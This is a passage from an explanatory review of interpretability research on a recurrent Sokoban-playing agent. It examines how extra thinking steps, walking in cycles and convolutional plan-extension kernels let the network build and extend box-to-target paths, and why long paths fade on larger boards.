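The reason for the drop beyond 16 steps isn't known. The network may drift into unfamiliar states, since an agent in training has little reason to wait that long while the board stays unchanged. A result from Bush and colleagues fits this idea. When they showed their network levels with no agent on the board, it still formed plans that connected boxes to targets, but in some levels the finished plan disappeared after many steps.

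The limits of extra thinking time are clearer on larger levels. The original network accepts only 10×10 boards because its final read-out stage has a fixed size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that work on boards of any size, then tested the network on a public collection of levels, giving it pauses of 2 to 128 thinking steps. On most sets of levels, two to four steps helped somewhat, and longer pauses brought no further benefit. In one set of 61 small levels, for example, two thinking steps raised the number solved from 53 to 57. The published figures use the best pause length for each set, which slightly overstates the benefit because some lengths will do better by chance.

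The effect of extra thinking time varies a lot between levels. The network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved another only with at least 32, and a third only with 128.

The most informative levels are the zig-zags, where the agent has to push boxes through a series of vertical lanes from one side of the board to the other. The route is long but simple. The network solved every such level up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. It pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route. Extra thinking time alone evidently doesn't let the network extend a path indefinitely.

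### When the benefit appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of extra thinking time during training by subtracting the solve rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, 3.5% of the full run. It grew a little more until 200 million steps, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

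They speculate that the network learns when to take extra time by itself, so a forced pause adds less. The benefit may also shrink simply because the unaided agent gets better at medium levels, leaving fewer failures for a pause to fix.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes for each copy. They counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies whose plans were easier for the probes to read also gained more levels, and the correlation was strong. This would be expected if the agent uses these plans to benefit from the thinking steps, but it is not strong evidence of a causal link, because most abilities improve early in training. The count also leaves out levels that the agent solved only without the thinking steps.

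Bush and colleagues also measured how much each copy's plan improved between the first and fifteenth tick. The copies that could improve their plans during the pause were also the ones that solved more levels because of it.

### What other networks gain

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the architecture. These are the reported gains on medium levels:

| Network | Thinking steps | Gain |
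|---|---|---|
| DRC networks, Guez and colleagues | up to 10 | about 5% |
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | 6 | 4.7% |
| DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | 5 | 5.3% |
| DRC(1,9), Bush and colleagues | 5 | 0.8% |
| Fully connected LSTM, Guez and colleagues | up to 10 | no improvement |

DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) both make nine layer updates per move, so five thinking steps add 45 updates in either network, and a signal can travel equally far in both. Yet DRC(9,1) gains over six times as much from the extra steps. DRC(1,9)'s plan did become more accurate during those steps, as measured by F1, so a rising F1 doesn't guarantee that many more levels get solved. The comparison is imperfect because DRC(1,9) reuses a single set of layer weights and is a weaker player overall. After 100 million training steps, it solved 84.9% of unseen levels, against 94.2% for DRC(9,1).

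Taufeeque and colleagues found that the smallest version, DRC(1,1), benefits from thinking steps much as DRC(3,3) does, and its plan also becomes longer and more accurate. But the plan is still worse, with an F1 of about 60% against 84% for DRC(3,3), and the probe is especially poor at predicting distant box moves. Longer pauses also don't help DRC(1,1) solve levels with longer solutions, although they do help DRC(3,3).

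A ResNet has no memory between moves, so the same observation always produces the same move probabilities, and thinking steps can't help it. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that its plan doesn't improve over the steps of an episode, but it does improve from layer to layer. Probes on single layers got better through about the first four layers, reaching an F1 of 63.9%. In a deeper ResNet with 24 blocks, Bush and colleagues found that box predictions improved until about the tenth block and agent predictions until about the sixteenth. A ResNet seems to refine its plan too, but only within a single pass.

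### Ordinary moves also provide thinking time

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) did the latest work on this trade-off between layers and time, in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move, with no extra ticks. Only some of the agents carried their memory from one move to the next. For each fixed amount of compute, the researchers varied the number of layers, and when they used fewer, they used the freed compute for wider layers or more units working in parallel.

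With the largest budget, these were the shares of unfiltered test levels solved after 50 million training steps:

| Layers | With carried memory | Without carried memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

The agents with memory did best with two to four layers, while those without it kept improving up to 16. A single layer is nearly useless on its own but very capable if its computation can continue at the next move. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that the agents with memory may have got worse with many layers because deep recurrent networks are harder to train.

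They also compared how the agents' plans developed. On 906 levels that the one-, two-, four- and eight-layer agents all solved, they decoded each agent's future moves, using probes set so that about 93% of the predictions were right. At first, the four-layer agent's plan covered more of its future moves than the two-layer agent's did, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. The one-layer agent also narrowed its gap with the eight-layer agent, but never quite closed it.

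Anokhin and colleagues compared agents with and without memory during normal play, and didn't force any agent to pause. Their results still help explain why pausing works. Every harmless move, such as walking down an empty corridor, gives a recurrent network more time to finish planning. A forced pause should matter most when a level requires an irreversible choice before the agent has made enough of these moves.

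### Search, spreading or delay?

The gain from thinking time has at least three possible explanations. The network may be searching more routes, signals may need time to cross the board and settle, or the pause may simply stop the agent from making a greedy push.

The computation during the pause must matter, because delay alone wouldn't help a ResNet, which would make the same greedy push after any number of repeats. The pause isn't strictly necessary, since the single arrow that Bush and colleagues added sometimes had the same effect. The agent lacks information about the far end of the corridor, and a pause is one way for it to get that information. To be useful, the information has to arrive before the agent blocks the corridor.

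The spreading explanation accounts for much of the evidence. It predicts that longer corridors need longer pauses, levels with longer solutions need more thinking, and shallow networks can catch up over several moves. It doesn't explain why DRC(1,9) gains so little even though its signals can travel as far as those in DRC(9,1), or why no amount of time gets the network through a 16×16 zig-zag. The network also has to compute the right thing at each square and keep the result stable, and more time doesn't ensure either.

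Bush and colleagues favour search as the explanation, arguing that a search working backwards from the end of the corridor would need more steps when the corridor is longer. It would, but so would a signal moving along the only possible path. Telling the two apart requires levels with different numbers of tempting wrong routes, since a search has to examine more positions when there are more of them.

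A comparison by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to this test. They solved the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest estimated total number of moves. This estimate is the number of moves made so far plus a guess at how many remain, for which they used each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. They then compared the number of positions A* expanded with the number of thinking steps DRC needed. They report no correlation in the main text, but a figure caption mentions a weak one towards the end of the range. Either way, the number of positions A* expands is a poor guide to how long DRC has to think.

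This counts somewhat against the search explanation, especially since thinking time tends to increase with solution length. But A*'s workload depends on how it estimates the remaining distance to the target. If a wall forces a long detour, A* may examine many positions that only look close to the target. A network that has learned to take walls into account could avoid most of those positions and still be searching. Taufeeque and colleagues leave this possibility open. A cleaner experiment would compare levels with equally long solutions but different numbers of plausible wrong routes.

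The current evidence best supports the explanation that the network fills in its plan at a limited speed, and the agent sometimes acts before the relevant part is ready. The network might also compare routes as it fills in the plan, but that isn't needed to explain the thinking-time results.

### Why a higher solve rate can't show backtracking

The results provide even less evidence about backtracking, which requires the network to give up a partial path after it fails, return to an earlier choice and try another option. In the corridor level, the network first plans to move the near box right, then changes the plan to move it down. This could be backtracking, but perhaps the path from the far end arrived late and overrode a weaker default, which would not require a path to fail or the network to return to an earlier choice.

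In other levels, the pause may only give the network time to finish a half-built path, without removing anything. The agent can solve the level in all of these cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by the solve rate. They have to follow a path inside the network as it runs into an obstacle, and see what disappears, in what order, and where the replacement begins.

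## Does the agent walk in circles to gain thinking time?

In one of the medium levels described above, the FAR.AI agent wandered up and down the board before touching a box, but went straight to a box when given six thinking steps first. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of FAR.AI's paper on this agent, suggested that the agent "paces", making useless moves because each one runs the network for three more ticks. Later versions of the paper added tests with probes and newly trained agents.

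### What a cycle costs

A cycle is a sequence of moves that returns the game to an earlier state, with the agent and all the boxes back where they were. Walking one square down and then back up is a cycle of length two. Cycles can overlap, since an agent that goes down, up, down, up returns to its starting square twice. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore merged cycles that visit the same states, which left 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels. If they ran all 50,000 levels in that set, the agent made about one cycle for every three or four levels.

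Cycles seem entirely wasteful. The agent always sees the whole Sokoban level, so it can't learn anything new about the board by walking around, and every step carries a 0.1 penalty and delays all later rewards.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study a general version of this puzzle. They add "thought actions" to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which change the agent's internal "thought state" but earn no reward and don't affect the world. They prove that an optimal policy never uses a thought action, because taking $k$ of them before a real action would delay every later reward by $k$ steps and make it worth only $\gamma^k$ as much, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.

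An agent in training doesn't have the best possible policy, though. Hanna and Corrado show that training can select a thought action if the agent's current policy performs better after it, by enough to outweigh the delay. In their toy example, an agent must reach a goal on a line of ten positions. Its starting policy walks towards the goal in one of its two thought states and away from it in the other. After one round of training, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly to the goal from nearby but still switches first when far away. After ten rounds, it no longer uses thought actions.

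Their model differs from DRC in two ways. It makes the agent either think or act at each step, whereas DRC computes during every move. It also rules out negative rewards, because an agent with free thought actions could otherwise keep thinking just to put off a penalty. In Sokoban that trick doesn't work, since a step in a cycle costs as much as any other. With the step penalty included, a cycle of $N$ steps pays for itself if

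$$\gamma^N v_{\text{after}} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} > v_{\text{now}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{now}}$ is the reward the agent can expect if it acts on its present plan, and $v_{\text{after}}$ is the reward it can expect from the same position after $N$ more steps of computation. With FAR.AI's discount of 0.97, an agent that expects a reward of 2 should make a four-step cycle only if the extra computation would raise its expected reward to at least about 2.7.

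Six thinking steps raise the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Finishing a 30-move level instead of failing it adds roughly 5 to the discounted reward, not counting the rewards for single boxes. So six steps of circling in every level would add about 0.25 to the average reward through extra solved levels, plus a little through shorter solutions, but penalties alone would subtract about 0.56. Circling can therefore increase the average reward only if the agent does it mostly in the levels where it helps.

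The toy agent stops thinking because it can eventually store the right move for every position. DRC has to work out each new level with nine layers of computation per move, so it may never have the right move stored for every position. Cycles could therefore still be worthwhile after two billion training steps.

### How good is the plan when a cycle starts?

Most of the 13,702 cycles start within the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is still forming. If the agent circles because its plan is unfinished, the plan should be worse when a cycle starts than at other moments equally early in an episode.

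Garriga-Alonso and colleagues checked this using the box probe on hard levels. They compared steps in cycles with steps from levels that had no cycle at that time, drawing both groups from the same distribution of time steps. Plans improve during an episode, so without this matching, any group of early steps would appear to have bad plans.

| Hard levels | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
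| F1 of the plan at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Change in plan length per step | +2.03 squares | +1.37 squares |

On medium levels the pattern is similar, with F1 rising by 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them.

The first row is the most convincing. The 17-point gap at matched times means that cycles tend to start when the plan is poor. It doesn't show that the poor plan causes the cycle, because the researchers matched steps by time and not by difficulty. Harder levels could produce both worse plans and more wandering.

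The faster growth in the cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plans improved at almost the same rate relative to what was left to fix. In the cycles, the plans had an F1 of 51%, and each step recovered 0.96 of the 48.9 missing points, or 2.0%. Outside the cycles, F1 was 68%, and each step recovered 0.60 of the 31.9 missing points, or 1.9%.

The difference in plan length has a similar problem. Outside a cycle, the agent is often pushing boxes, and each push uses up a square of the plan. This may explain some of the gap between 2.03 and 1.37.

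A step in a cycle gives the network time to compute, as do the ordinary moves that Anokhin and colleagues studied, so it probably isn't a special kind of thinking step. The main difference is that the agent doesn't commit itself to anything by taking it.

### Replacing the walk with a pause

If the agent circles to gain computation, giving it that computation another way should make the circling unnecessary. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this in two places.

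They first added thinking steps at the start of the episode and counted the cycles in the agent's first five real steps. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these cycles. Extra thinking time removed about 60% of the early cycles in the smallest network, DRC(1,1).

They then looked at cycles throughout the episode. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of length $N$, they instead held the game still for $N$ thinking steps and then let the agent play on. The board is the same after the pause as it would have been after the cycle, and the network has run for the same number of ticks. During the pause, however, the network receives the same image $N$ times instead of images of the agent moving around.

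In at least 60% of levels, the game then went through exactly the same states as after the real cycle for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution. In these cases, the network's observations during the cycle made no difference to what the agent did next.

A higher number from the same experiment has become better known. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR.AI's blog post about the work, write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network got thinking time first, and that this "confirms" that it uses them to form a plan. The paper's appendix shows what the researchers counted. The 82.39% is the share of cases in which no cycle started during the $N$ steps after the pause. The percentages differ because they measure different things:

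| Change | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six thinking steps at the start | cycles in the first five steps | about 75% fewer |
| A pause instead of each cycle | no cycle starts on the very next step | 86.74% |
| A pause instead of each cycle | no cycle starts within $N$ steps | 82.39% |
| A pause instead of each cycle | the same states for 30 steps | at least 60% of levels |

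The 82.39% test is fairly lenient. For a two-step cycle it covers only the next two steps, so an agent that paused, took two useful steps and then began to circle would pass. An agent that stopped circling but chose a different route would also pass, although it would fail the 30-step test. The post's wording suggests that the cycles disappeared permanently, but the experiment didn't measure that.

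Still, the result is hard to explain if the cycles are unrelated to computation. The researchers chose moments when the agent would have begun a cycle without the pause, and the pause changes only how long the network runs.

These tests can't show whether the agent needed all $N$ steps. A single thinking step might have been enough to replace a six-step cycle, and trying shorter pauses would settle this. A cycle may be much longer than the computation that ends it, because an agent that has walked three squares the wrong way has to walk three squares back, even if its plan was ready after the first.

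### Agents that can stand still more cheaply

To see what an agent would do if it could stand still, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents for 800 million steps with a "no-op", an action that does nothing. They tried no-op penalties from 0.05, half the penalty for a move, to 0.1, the same as for a move.

When the no-op carried a smaller penalty, agents used it more, while the total number of steps in cycles stayed roughly constant. A no-op leaves the game state unchanged, so by the definition above it is a cycle of length one and counts toward that total. Standing still therefore replaced some of the walking in circles.

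This is what we would expect if the time is useful and the walking isn't. It is also the only one of these tests that measures what training selects for. The substitution tests show what a trained agent does when experimenters add the pauses, whereas these agents learned to pause on their own when pausing was penalized less.

The agents' solve rates ranged from 70% to 60%, which complicates the comparison. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this similar performance, but ten percentage points is about twice the gain from six thinking steps. An agent that fails more levels also spends more steps in levels it can no longer solve, where its best option is the action with the smallest penalty. Some of the extra no-ops may therefore be unrelated to planning. It would help to know whether the plan improves during the no-ops, as it does during cycles.

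### Cycles with other causes

A cycle is defined by what happens on the board, so it can have more than one cause. Some cycles may simply be mistakes, since an imperfect agent will sometimes take a pointless step and have to undo it. But random mistakes probably don't explain most cycles, because they would be unlikely to cluster in the first five steps or to start when the plan is unusually poor. We also wouldn't expect six repeats of the same image to remove three quarters of the early cycles if most were random mistakes.

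Another cause of cycles is that the level is already unsolvable. In the earlier example where the agent blocked the way for box B, it placed two other boxes and then mostly stayed where it was. The agent has no action for standing still, so it was presumably walking into walls, and each such step counts as a cycle. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues exclude cycles in levels that have become unsolvable. The remaining cycles are also unlikely to have this cause because they tend to come in the first few steps, when the agent has rarely had the chance to ruin a level.

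The agent may also walk in cycles because it wavers between plans, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one to the right and one to the left. The agent walks three steps to the right, returns to its starting square and then goes left. This six-step cycle gives the agent 18 ticks of computation, but it looks more like a change of plan than a way to gain thinking time.

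The researchers also intervened in this level by using the agent probe to strengthen the arrows along one of the routes on the first step. The agent followed the right-hand route to the end when they strengthened that one, and went left immediately, without the detour, when they strengthened the left-hand route. The network got no extra thinking time in either case, so breaking the tie was enough to remove the cycle.

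Most of the evidence for pacing fits wavering just as well. If two routes are competing, the plan will be poor at the start of the cycle and improve as one of them becomes dominant. A pause would also remove the cycle, because the competition could finish before the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level with two equally good routes for a box, where both are active at first and the slightly stronger one prevails within the first two steps. An agent that had to walk during those two steps could easily start in the wrong direction.

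The no-op experiment is some evidence for pacing, since the new agents learned to use the no-op, which is an easy way to wait. But an agent may also stand still because it has no clear preference between directions. A better test would sort the cycles by shape. A wavering agent should walk along a possible route before it turns back, while an agent that only needs time could step back and forth anywhere. Wavering should also be more common when two routes are nearly equal, and pacing when there is a single long route.

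The agent can also get stuck in a loop that gives it plenty of time to compute but doesn't improve its plan. In one medium training level, it pushes a box onto a target, takes it off again, puts a second box on the same target, and keeps swapping the two. Each swap earns 1 and loses 1, so the rewards cancel out, and the agent still loses reward for every step. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time keeps undoing one goal to achieve another. They say such cases are rare.

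### Does the agent represent that it needs time?

In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the earlier findings by saying that the policy "seeks test-time compute when needed". This phrase could mean only that cycles tend to occur when more computation would help, which the evidence supports fairly well. A much stronger reading is that something inside the network represents a need for more time, and that this leads the agent to circle.

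Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a "pacing probe" to predict from the network's activations whether the agent was currently in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that predicts a cycle at every step. The 12.8% baseline implies that about 7% of the steps in the data were part of a cycle. The researchers conclude that the network probably doesn't represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

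The result is weak evidence in either direction. The probe did better than the constant guess, so the activations contain some information about cycles, and a linear probe may have missed part of the signal. More importantly, the data left out the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles start.

Being in a cycle also differs from needing time to think. Whether a step belongs to a cycle depends on whether the agent later returns to the same state, and a network could represent that its plan is unfinished without predicting that return. A more direct test would be to probe for whether a few thinking steps would change the agent's next move.

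The agent could also benefit from walking in circles without any such signal. Training may have taught the network to push a box only when the activation for that push is strong, since a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. While the plan is incomplete, the activation would be weak, so the agent would make a harmless move instead. Each such move would give the network another three ticks to extend the plan, until the activation is strong enough for the agent to push. This mechanism is a guess, but it would produce cycles at about the right moments, and training could reinforce it because it earns more reward.

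A different Boxoban agent shows that a simple rule can allocate thinking time without estimating how much is needed. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built an agent that runs the same block of its network repeatedly before each move. After every loop, it compares the new action probabilities $p_\ell$ with the previous ones and stops when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\ell-1}\,|\,p_\ell) < \tau.$$

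The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, so the agent moves once its choice has stopped changing. In the levels it solved, the agent used more loops when more pushes remained. Its success rate was roughly twice that of a comparison network with 16 times as many parameters and no repeated block.

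Loops don't set this agent back in the game, because nothing on the board moves until it chooses an action. DRC must choose a move after three ticks, whether or not its preference has settled. If the preference changes from one step to the next, the agent may walk one way and then back. Unstable preferences could therefore give DRC extra time on difficult levels by accident, and there would be no training pressure to remove the habit where the extra time helps.

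### Walking back and taking back a plan

As with the return trip in the third example level, walking back doesn't show what happened to the internal plan. The network may have been lengthening one route throughout a cycle without removing anything. It can also drop part of a route during a thinking step, while the agent stands still.

In the two-route level, the agent switched from the right-hand route to an equally good one on the left. It could have followed the right-hand route to the end, as it did after the intervention, so even this level isn't a case of the agent giving up on a failed plan.

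The probe measurements show that the plan grows by about two squares per step, but this is a net figure. A plan that gains five squares and loses three also grows by two, so the measurements don't show what the network removes during a cycle either.

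## How does the plan get longer?

The probes show that the plan grows, but not how. In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of the path-channels paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the convolution weights that feed the path channels. These weights are the same on every level, so a pattern in them is more informative than a picture of any single plan.

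### The encoder marks the first squares

At the start of a level, the hidden state holds no plan, so the first pieces of path must come from the board. The encoder's filters and the first gate weights combine into 9×9 kernels, and Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the ones that feed the first layer's box-movement channels.

Take a channel for box moves to the right. Where its kernel finds a box, it activates squares to the right of the box, because a box pushed right will pass through them. Where it finds a target, it activates squares to the *left*, because a box pushed right onto that target has to come from there. The agent has the same effect as a box. (One of the rightward channels responds only to boxes and the agent.)

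The other directions work the same way, so each box starts with short stubs of path leading away from it, and each target starts with stubs leading into it. The stubs don't pair particular boxes with particular targets. In the level mentioned earlier where a box has two equally good routes, both routes were visible in the channels by the second tick.

### Straight on first, then around corners

The stubs grow through what Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*. These are 3×3 blocks of weights in the recurrent layers, and they come in two types.

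*Linear* extension kernels continue a path in the same direction. In the convolution formula given earlier, a forward kernel for a rightward channel has a large weight at $a=-1$, so each square reads its left neighbour. If a box will move right from that neighbour, the kernel raises the activation for moving right from this square too. A backward kernel has its large weight at $a=+1$ and reads the right neighbour, which lets a path grow from the target towards the box. (This ignores the small offsets between channels and the board.)

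*Turn* extension kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Suppose the right channel is active at some square, meaning that the box will move right from there. The box might then go up from the next square, or it might have reached the first square by moving up from the square below. A kernel from the right channel to the up channel can cover both cases, using one weight for the square to the right and another for the square below. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same turn kernel handles both forward and backward turns.

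The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path normally continues straight and turns when the way ahead is blocked. In their 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque and colleagues say that paths first extend straight, then turn near walls or near squares where a path already runs in a perpendicular direction.

These two kernel types don't fully explain where paths grow. Paths tend to head towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues list this among the behaviours they don't yet understand.

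### What stops a path

Negative contributions to the path channels stop the linear kernels from extending a path through walls or past targets. They appear at targets, at walls and at squares next to boxes, and come from either the encoder or the entity channels, which mark where targets and other objects are.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this for a finished path running right from a box to a target. The forward and backward kernels never switch off, so they keep pushing activation past both ends of the path. The path stops growing because the encoder and the target channels add negative values there, which cancel the extra activation.

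The network builds the agent's path to a box in a similar way. The agent-movement channels have their own linear kernels, which extend the path between the agent and the box. Negative signals stop these paths at the agent and at boxes.

The encoder also shortens the plan as the agent carries it out. When a new image arrives, the kernels that detect the agent and the boxes add activation of the opposite sign to the plan at the agent's and boxes' new positions. This erases the move the agent has just made, so squares can disappear from the plan simply because the agent has finished with them.

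### A corridor in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented weights. A box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 8. Let $r(x)$ be the activation of a single box-right channel at square $x$, starting at 0 everywhere. Each convolution updates it by

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x) + 0.9\,\max\big(r_{\text{old}}(x-1),\ r_{\text{old}}(x+1)\big),$$

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The term $s(x)$ stands for the signal from the board. It is 1 at the box and at square 7, where the encoder marks the approach to the target. At the target it is −1, which is the stopping signal, and it is 0 everywhere else.

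| Convolution | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The path grows by one square per convolution at each end until the ends meet at square 4, after which nothing changes. The target would receive 0.9 from square 7, but the stopping signal lowers this to −0.1, which counts as 0. Without that signal, the path would continue past the target.

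If the path grew only from the box, it would take seven convolutions instead of four to reach square 7, and its activation there would be 0.53. Building from both ends is faster and keeps activation higher in the middle of the path.

Turn kernels with a weight of 0.6 let the plan add a corner. On open floor, the next square gets 0.9 for going straight and 0.6 for turning, so going straight is stronger. If that square lies just before a wall, the stopping signal cancels the straight continuation, leaving only the turn.

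Unlike the simplified model, the real network adds the contributions from neighbouring squares instead of taking the larger one, passes them through gates, and spreads the plan over many channels and three layers. It also allows negative activations, which pruning requires.

### How the two ends meet

Each square holds a direction. When a chain of directions from a box reaches a chain from a target and the directions agree, the two chains already form a complete route, so the network needs no separate operation to join them.

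Bush and colleagues saw this construction in their own agent before anyone had explained it in terms of the weights. They used probes to decode the planned pushes at successive ticks or steps, and give five examples each of paths growing forward from boxes, backward from targets and in several places at once. In one level, a path grows forward from the bottom-right box until it meets one that has grown backward from the top-right target. In another, paths grow backward from the two top targets during the same tick.

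They call this parallelized bidirectional search. Ordinary search programs usually extend one position at a time, whereas a convolution updates every square at once, so extending a second or third path takes no extra time. This fits their observation that the network also forms plans in levels with five or six boxes, although it trained only on levels with four. They point out that Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning from both ends, because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

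The evidence is qualitative, because Bush and colleagues built the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see and don't count how often each pattern occurs. The pictures also leave some doubt about whether anything moves across the board. A probe labels each square with its highest-scoring option, either a direction or "never". If a faint version of the whole route existed from the start and grew stronger from the ends inwards, the decoded arrows would appear to spread in the same way.

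The weight analysis makes that much less likely, because it identifies connections that pass activation from each square to the next in both directions. It also explains why straight sections tend to come before turns. But Bush and colleagues didn't analyse their own network's weights, so the best explanation of paths growing from both ends comes from a different network than the best pictures of them.

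The speed is also about right. Taufeeque and colleagues write that paths on a 20×20 board extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and target "within the first four steps". They probably mean four *ticks*, because the picture they cite is from the first tick of the second step. If the encoder marks about four squares at the first tick and the path then grows one square per tick, it reaches seven squares by the fourth tick. If it grew one square per layer, it could reach about 15. The observed range is closer to the slower rate. They suggest that having several channels for each direction, spread over the layers, helps the plan extend faster than one square per tick.

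### The first route to connect usually wins

This way of building paths could explain why the agent usually takes short routes. A short route has fewer squares to fill in, so its two ends tend to meet sooner. The network then strengthens the finished route and suppresses the alternatives through competition between directions, which the next section explains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 squares long on the left and 7 on the right. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state but left out the last few squares:

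| Missing squares, long route | Missing squares, short route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | long |
| 3 | 2 | short |

When the two routes had equally far to go, the long one won because its straight approach gave it a higher activation on arrival. With one more square missing, the long route lost. The total length of the routes didn't decide either case.

They conclude that the path channels contain no measure of route length, even though training penalises every step. The agent tends to choose short routes because those usually connect first. The network can pick a route almost twice as long as the alternative if the longer one has a head start. This result comes from only one level with an artificial starting state, so it can't show that length never matters.

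### How much of the game do the kernels contain?

A search algorithm needs a *transition model*, a rule that gives the positions an action can lead to. For Sokoban it has the form

$$s' = f(s, a),$$

where $s$ contains the positions of the agent and all the boxes, $a$ is a move and $s'$ is the resulting position.

In the first version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the extension kernels are a transition model in the sense that they encode the game's dynamics. The later version uses the more cautious phrase "some components of a transition model", which fits better. The linear kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stopping signals encode that it can't enter a wall. Together they make most possible continuations legal, at least as far as walls are concerned.

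But the kernels only extend the path of one box at a time and never produce a new board. A full model would also update the agent and keep track of every other box. The stopping signals depend on the current board, so the kernels alone can't account for a square that will be free because one box moves away before another arrives.

They also leave out where the agent has to stand. If a box has a wall on its left, the agent can't push it right, yet the linear rule would still draw a path to the right. In a similar example from Bush and colleagues, their network first plans to push a box up through a corridor, although the agent can't get underneath it, and switches to a longer route over the next few steps. That network clearly takes the agent's access into account eventually, but it can't do so through the simple extension rule.

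Bush and colleagues use the broader notion of an "implicit" world model. They argue that the network's map can represent a series of future actions and predict their relevant effects, and that this is enough for planning. Both descriptions can be right, because the map as a whole may contain knowledge that the extension kernels lack. Neither shows that the network can simulate an arbitrary sequence of moves.

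### Do other networks learn the same kernels?

In the first version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues analysed the weights of only one network. They were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks would work the same way, mainly because networks trained by different groups perform similarly and benefit from thinking time. This argument is weak because networks can behave alike for different reasons.

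The later version adds the four copies trained from other random starts. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these networks also have extension kernels and the weights that make directions compete. This is much better evidence that training reliably produces the mechanism, although all five networks share an architecture and a training method.

The published demonstration of pruning comes only from the original network. It is a case study that follows one path as it runs into a wall and shrinks back, and it includes an intervention to test the cause. The four new networks have similar parts, so they may well prune in the same way.

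According to captions in the later version, most individual kernels don't show the idealised pattern. The pattern can still hold for their combined effect, because many channels contribute to each gate.

### Why long paths fade

Larger boards reveal a limit that 10×10 levels mostly hide. Taufeeque and colleagues report these results on the public collection of levels mentioned earlier:

| Board size | Levels solved |
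|---|---|
| Both dimensions at most 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Size explains only part of the drop, because larger levels often have more boxes and harder solutions. The probe-based read-out that makes larger boards possible is also imperfect, and picked the same move as the original on only 77.9% of steps in medium levels.

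The zig-zag levels are a cleaner test because only the length of the route changes, and the network fails on them from 16×16 upwards. Taufeeque and colleagues found a likely reason on a 40×40 board, where the activation in the path channels fades as the path gets longer. They think training on 10×10 boards made the weights only as strong as those boards required.

The corridor example behaves the same way. If an activation below 0.3 is too weak to continue a path, a path that grows only from the box stops after 11 squares, because $0.9^{11}$ is 0.31 and $0.9^{12}$ is 0.28. Waiting longer doesn't extend the path, because the activation has already settled at those values. This would explain why extra thinking steps don't help with the larger zig-zags.

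If fading is the problem, stronger weights should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that read the hidden states ($V_q$ and $R_q$) by 1.2, without changing the encoder or training the network further. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

They also tried a level that they use to study pruning and can enlarge to any size. The original network solves it at 20×20 but fails at 30×30 and 40×40. The main text of the paper's later version gives 1.4 as the factor that fixes the 40×40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2. The 1.2 figure is more likely to be correct, because the appendix also shows the same level with a factor of 1.4, and there the plan is stuck in a loop and the activations on other squares change chaotically from step to step.

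The corridor weights show how a small increase can help while a larger one causes trouble. Multiplied by 1.2, the linear weight rises from 0.9 to 1.08, so a straight path no longer fades. Now consider a closed ring of 12 squares with four corners, where each square activates the next. One trip around the ring multiplies the activation by

$$0.6^4 \times 0.9^8 \times k^{12},$$

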